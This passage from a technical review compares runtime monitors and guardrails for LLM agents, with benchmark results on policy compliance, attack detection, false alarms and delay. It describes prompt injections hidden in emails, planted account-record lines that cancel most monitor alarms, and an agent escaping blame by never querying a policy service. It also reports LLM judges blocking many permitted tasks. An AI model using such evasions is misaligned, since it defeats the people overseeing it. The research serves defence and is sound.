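The two methods differ when an action creates an obligation that the agent cannot meet alone. Suppose every cancellation must lead to a refund, and every refund needs a manager's prior approval. The agent cancels an order before asking for approval. Agent-C's solver allows the cancellation because it finds a compliant continuation, in which the manager approves and the agent issues the refund. If the manager then refuses, the agent can no longer comply. A guardrail with no assumption about the manager would fire at the cancellation, because the agent should have obtained approval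 first.

ContrAgent can lead an agent into a dead end even when nobody else is involved, because it checks each contract separately. Suppose one contract requires the agent's next action after a delete to be a check of the archive, and another requires it to be a message to the user. Each guarantee can still be met on its own after a delete, so the gate allows the delete. It must then block every next action, because the agent can take only one at a time. Xiao and colleagues test in advance whether all the contracts in a library can hold together, but this pair passes because both contracts hold in a run without deletes.

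ContrAgent's assumptions also reintroduce a weakness of the plain implication. Xiao and colleagues let an assumption mention only facts that the environment decides. This excludes formulas such as b ∨ X F d, which the agent can make true by deleting. But a tool returns a result only if the agent calls it, so the agent can still make an assumption false by not calling a tool. Suppose a contract assumes that a policy service confirms the customer's authorisation at some point, and guarantees that no refund exceeds $42. An agent refunds $50 and never queries the service. The assumption is false at the end of the run, so the finished log is scored as the environment's failure, not the agent's. During the run, ContrAgent would have blocked the refund, because the confirmation could still have come.

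If a goal has no deadline, ContrAgent treats the end of the session as the deadline. It reminds the agent of every open obligation, such as an unsent confirmation, and records a violation if the session ends before the obligation is met.

Two systems can intervene before a rule is broken. An extended version of TRAC samples the model's possible actions over the next three steps and intervenes if too many samples contain violations. The samples contain no new input from the environment. In the running example, no backup would ever follow a sampled delete, so every delete would look like a certain violation of G(d → X b), however reliable the backup service is. ProbGuard can make the opposite error. If an agent deletes one file per run and the service made the backup in 99 of 100 recorded runs, the estimated probability of staying safe after the delete is about 0.99. With θ = 0.9, ProbGuard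 does not react to the delete, although the delete is an unsafe move.

| System | Earliest alarm or intervention | Can it come at an unsafe move that has not yet broken the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec | when the agent proposes an action that a rule forbids | no, unless someone writes a separate rule against the move |
| Agent-C | when the agent proposes a call that leaves no compliant continuation | no |
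| ContrAgent | when the agent proposes a call that makes a guarantee permanently false, or somewhat later | no |
| TRAC | after the step that makes the formula permanently false, or somewhat later | no |
| TRAC with prediction | when too many sampled continuations contain a violation | yes, but without a guarantee |
| MonPoly, as Kekatos and colleagues used it | at the recorded call that breaks a rule | no |
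| ProbGuard | when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below θ | yes, but without a guarantee |

### Violations prevented and tasks lost

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a second language model plays the customer. They compared Agent-C with AgentSpec, DynaGuard, and an agent with no guardrail. DynaGuard is a language model that checks each call against the written policy. The table gives the results for the agent model Qwen3-32B. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

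| Guardrail | Retail: kept to policy | Retail: completed | Airline: kept to policy | Airline: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
| Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |

Agent-C scores 100 percent by design because it refuses every call that would break the formal policy. This score does not show that the formal policy matches the written one. The completion figures are more informative, but they exclude tasks that an agent completed while breaking the policy. An agent could therefore get a higher figure by doing the same tasks in a permitted way, without completing more of them.

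Agent-C improved stronger models less on ordinary tasks. Without a guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the policy in 93 percent of retail tasks and 70 percent of airline tasks. Agent-C raised both figures to 100 percent, and completion rose from 76.5 to 80.5 percent for retail tasks and from 42.0 to 43.5 percent for airline tasks. The difference was larger in 17 adversarial retail tasks, where the customer pressed for something the policy forbids. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden request in five of them without a guardrail and in none with Agent-C. The 77.4 percent baseline for this model in the paper's abstract combines ordinary tasks (about 86 percent) and adversarial tasks (about 35 percent).

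Xiao and colleagues ran a live test on SOPBench, which covers seven kinds of customer service, including banking and healthcare. The policy permits some of the benchmark's tasks and forbids others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Policy in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
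| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

The two methods that rely on a language model to apply the policy blocked many permitted tasks, and the problem grew worse with longer policies. With ten or more rules, the agent with the policy in its prompt completed only 18 percent of permitted tasks, while the agent under ContrAgent completed all of them. On a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt stopped only 45 percent of forbidden tasks. ContrAgent still stopped 98 percent, though the weaker agent completed only 68 percent of permitted tasks. Some permitted tasks failed because the agent did not try again after a block, although it could have. In healthcare, this lowered completion from 90 to 83 percent.

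The 98 percent figure may be optimistic. When Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models, the same contracts caught about 75 percent of 5,435 unsafe runs, and only 55 percent of the 95 from Gemini 2.5 Flash. They attribute the misses to rules missing from the library. False alarms occurred in under 1 percent of safe runs for 19 of the 23 models.

*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* tested prediction in three simulated settings: delivering parcels by truck, cooking a meal and mixing paints. The agents saw the rules at every step but sometimes broke them anyway. When the predicted risk was too high, TRAC did one of three things:

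- It drew five outputs from the model and kept the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It added the remaining formula, in plain language, to the prompt.
- It used the output of a copy of the model whose prompt contained only the rules and not the task.

For every combination of model and setting, at least one of these responses reduced violations, and the agents' rewards stayed similar. The size of the reduction varied between models and settings.

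ProbGuard interfered more with task completion. In simulated household work, warnings in the agent's prompt reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 percent, while the agent completed 80 percent as many tasks as without monitoring. Halting the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94 percent, but the agent completed fewer tasks than with warnings. Wang and colleagues also tested the system on Apollo, a driving system that does not use a language model. Warnings came 0.01 to 15.84 seconds before a violation with θ = 0.3, and 0.77 to 38.66 seconds before with θ = 0.7. The Markov chains came from only 30 recorded runs per scenario, too few for the statistical guarantee that the method offers in principle.

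### How much history adds to per-call rules

Kekatos and colleagues provide the clearest comparison because they replayed the same recorded runs and changed only the rule. AgentDojo contains runs in which text hidden in emails or documents is meant to redirect an office assistant. STAC contains chains of tool calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful action.

Kekatos and colleagues began with five general rules, such as "no payment without an earlier approval". Because the recordings contained so few approvals, these amounted to per-call rules. The rules flagged 72 percent of the 483 STAC chains and 70 percent of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o, but also 29 percent of GPT-4o's harmless runs. In banking tasks, they flagged 79 percent of the harmless runs, because legitimate banking consists largely of payments.

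They then changed the rule to take history into account. In banking, the new rule flags a payment only if the payee does not appear in earlier account records, and in office tasks it flags an email only if the recipient does not appear in an earlier directory entry.

| Rule | Successful attacks flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Banking: any payment | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| Banking: payment to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
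| Office tasks: anything sent out | 42.5% | 15.2% |
| Office tasks: email to an unknown recipient | 39.2% | 10.9% |

Using history reduced false alarms here but could not find more attacks, because each new rule fires only where the old one did. The table covers only 25 harmless banking runs and 46 harmless office runs. Across all the models in the collection, using history removed 75 false alarms from 700 harmless banking runs and 37 from 1,376 harmless office runs.

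In other cases, a violation can be detected only by checking earlier calls. Xiao and colleagues constructed four runs in which every call is acceptable by itself, including one with three transfers where the limit is two. ContrAgent caught all four, so it detected violations that a per-call check necessarily misses. We cannot infer from these constructed runs how often such violations occur. In the recorded SOPBench runs, rules that compare a value with a limit accounted for at least 74 percent of ContrAgent's catches for every model. Many of these comparisons need only the current call and the customer's record.

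Agent-C's lead over AgentSpec may come partly from its ability to query the tools' data, for instance to find out who owns an order. Kamath and colleagues did not test this ability separately from the temporal rules, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of tracking history either.

If a rule relies on history, an attacker who can write to that history can plant a line that looks like an account record and make an unknown payee appear known. In tests by Kekatos and colleagues, such lines cancelled 94 percent of the correct alarms in banking and 99 percent in office tasks. They then counted a payee or recipient as known only if the record came in reply to a lookup that the agent had made itself. After this change, the planted lines cancelled no alarms, and detection and false alarms on the original runs stayed the same.

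ContrAgent uses a similar rule on AgentDojo, blocking a consequential call if its target came from a tool's output and is not legitimate for the task. In a replay of runs from 22 models, this reduced the attack success rate from 18.0 to 5.3 percent. However, Xiao and colleagues used the benchmark's reference solution for each task to decide which targets were legitimate, and organisations have no such solutions for real work. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82 percent involved no harmful tool call (some only distracted the agent, for example), so no rule on tool calls could have stopped them.

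Kekatos and colleagues also measured how early the general rules fired. In 52 percent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, an alarm came before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In 18 percent the first alarm came at that call, and in 30 percent there was no alarm. These rules fire on any risky action, including one that belongs to the user's own task, so an early alarm does not necessarily mean that the rule detected the attack.

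Recordings that contain both user approvals and labelled attacks would allow a fairer test of temporal rules. AgentDojo runs contain a single message from the user, who therefore has no chance to approve anything. In τ-bench, where the customer stays in the conversation, 52.5 percent of 1,980 recorded runs contain explicit permission before the agent changes any data. But τ-bench recordings contain no labelled attacks, so Kekatos and colleagues could not measure detection on them.

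### Auditing finished runs

An organisation could also ask a language model to read the log and find the violations. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* compared this approach with TRAC on logs from three simulated settings. TRAC also used a language model, but only to determine which atoms were true at each step. Even with a small model in this role, TRAC performed as well as or better than much larger models that looked for the violations themselves.

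The comparison favours TRAC in one respect, because the correct answers came from TRAC itself with perfect labels. TRAC could therefore lose points only through labelling errors, while a judge could also lose points by counting repeated violations differently. But the judges' scores did not reliably improve when they received the correct labels, which suggests that their main difficulty was reasoning about time.

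A second experiment isolated this difficulty. The models read artificial logs of coloured shapes and animals and judged whether event A occurred and event B followed later. Smaller models began to fail when about ten steps separated the two events, and did little better than guessing as the gap grew. Frontier models handled this formula well with gaps of up to 1,000 steps, but their accuracy fell when the formula branched into sixteen possible sequences of events. More rules and more facts per step had similar effects. A formal monitor with correct labels makes no such errors, however far apart the events are.

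Xiao and colleagues used ContrAgent to audit 4,464 runs from τ²-bench, another customer-service benchmark, which scores only the final result. Claude 3.7 reached the right result in all four attempts on 60 percent of the retail tasks, but there was no task on which it also followed all 37 formalised rules in all four attempts. Nearly all of this difference comes from one rule, which forbids the agent to write to the user and call a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of retail tasks with four correct and compliant attempts rises from 0 to 59 percent. A count of violations can therefore depend heavily on a single rule about format, and a manager needs to see which rules the agent broke before judging it by the total.

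### From text and tool calls to atoms

Label accuracy varies more between settings than between models. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* measured six models as labellers. In the science setting, all of them were 98 or 99 percent accurate. In the cooking setting, the smallest model reached 87 percent and the others 98 or 99. In the truck setting, every model reached only 77 to 79 percent. One possible reason is that a fact such as "this area of the truck is free" depends on earlier actions, while the labelling prompt covers a single action.

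The version of TRAC used in these experiments restarts after each verdict so that one wrong label does not determine every later verdict in the run, as it can when the alarm is permanent.

Tool calls are easier to label than free text, but mistakes still occur. Kekatos and colleagues assigned tools to kinds of action by searching for keywords in their names. The results exactly matched their hand labels for 47 of 54 tools. In an early version, the keyword "ack", meant to find acknowledgements, also matched the name of the messaging service Slack. The monitor therefore treated adding or removing a Slack user as an approval, which silenced every later rule in the run. Correcting the error raised detection in the Slack tasks from 40 to 64 percent.

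Label accuracy matters less when the atoms come directly from the tools' records. On SOPBench, the most influential atom records whether the goal action succeeded. When Xiao and colleagues replaced its label with the true value, the share of unsafe runs that ContrAgent caught rose only from 75.1 to 75.4 percent.

The choice of rules and patterns can matter far more. R-Judge contains 571 records of agent behaviour, 301 of them unsafe. Many of the dangers come from what a text means, as with bad advice. The general rules of Kekatos and colleagues flagged 24 percent of the unsafe records and 16 percent of the safe ones. Xiao and colleagues wrote contracts from R-Judge's list of risks. These contracts flagged 87 percent of the unsafe records, and 97 percent of their alarms were correct. Contracts fitted so closely to one collection may do worse on others.

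### Delay

Checking a formula takes almost no time. ContrAgent's median delay before a call was 0.1 milliseconds on SOPBench and 0.6 milliseconds on τ²-bench, with 43 contracts to check. ProbGuard took less than 50 milliseconds per decision for the household agent and about 100 for the driving system. TRAC's predictions take more computation because each one requires several additional outputs from the model.

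Making the agent try again adds more delay than the check itself. With Qwen3-32B, an ordinary τ-bench task took 333 seconds on average without a guardrail, 409 with AgentSpec, 480 with Agent-C and 494 with DynaGuard. Agent-C can limit this delay when it has access to the model's word-by-word output, because it can then discard only the faulty part of a call, such as one argument. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, this method used 40 percent fewer output tokens in retail tasks and 54 percent fewer in airline tasks than asking the model to write the whole call again. It also raised the share of completed retail tasks from 36.5 to 42.1 percent.
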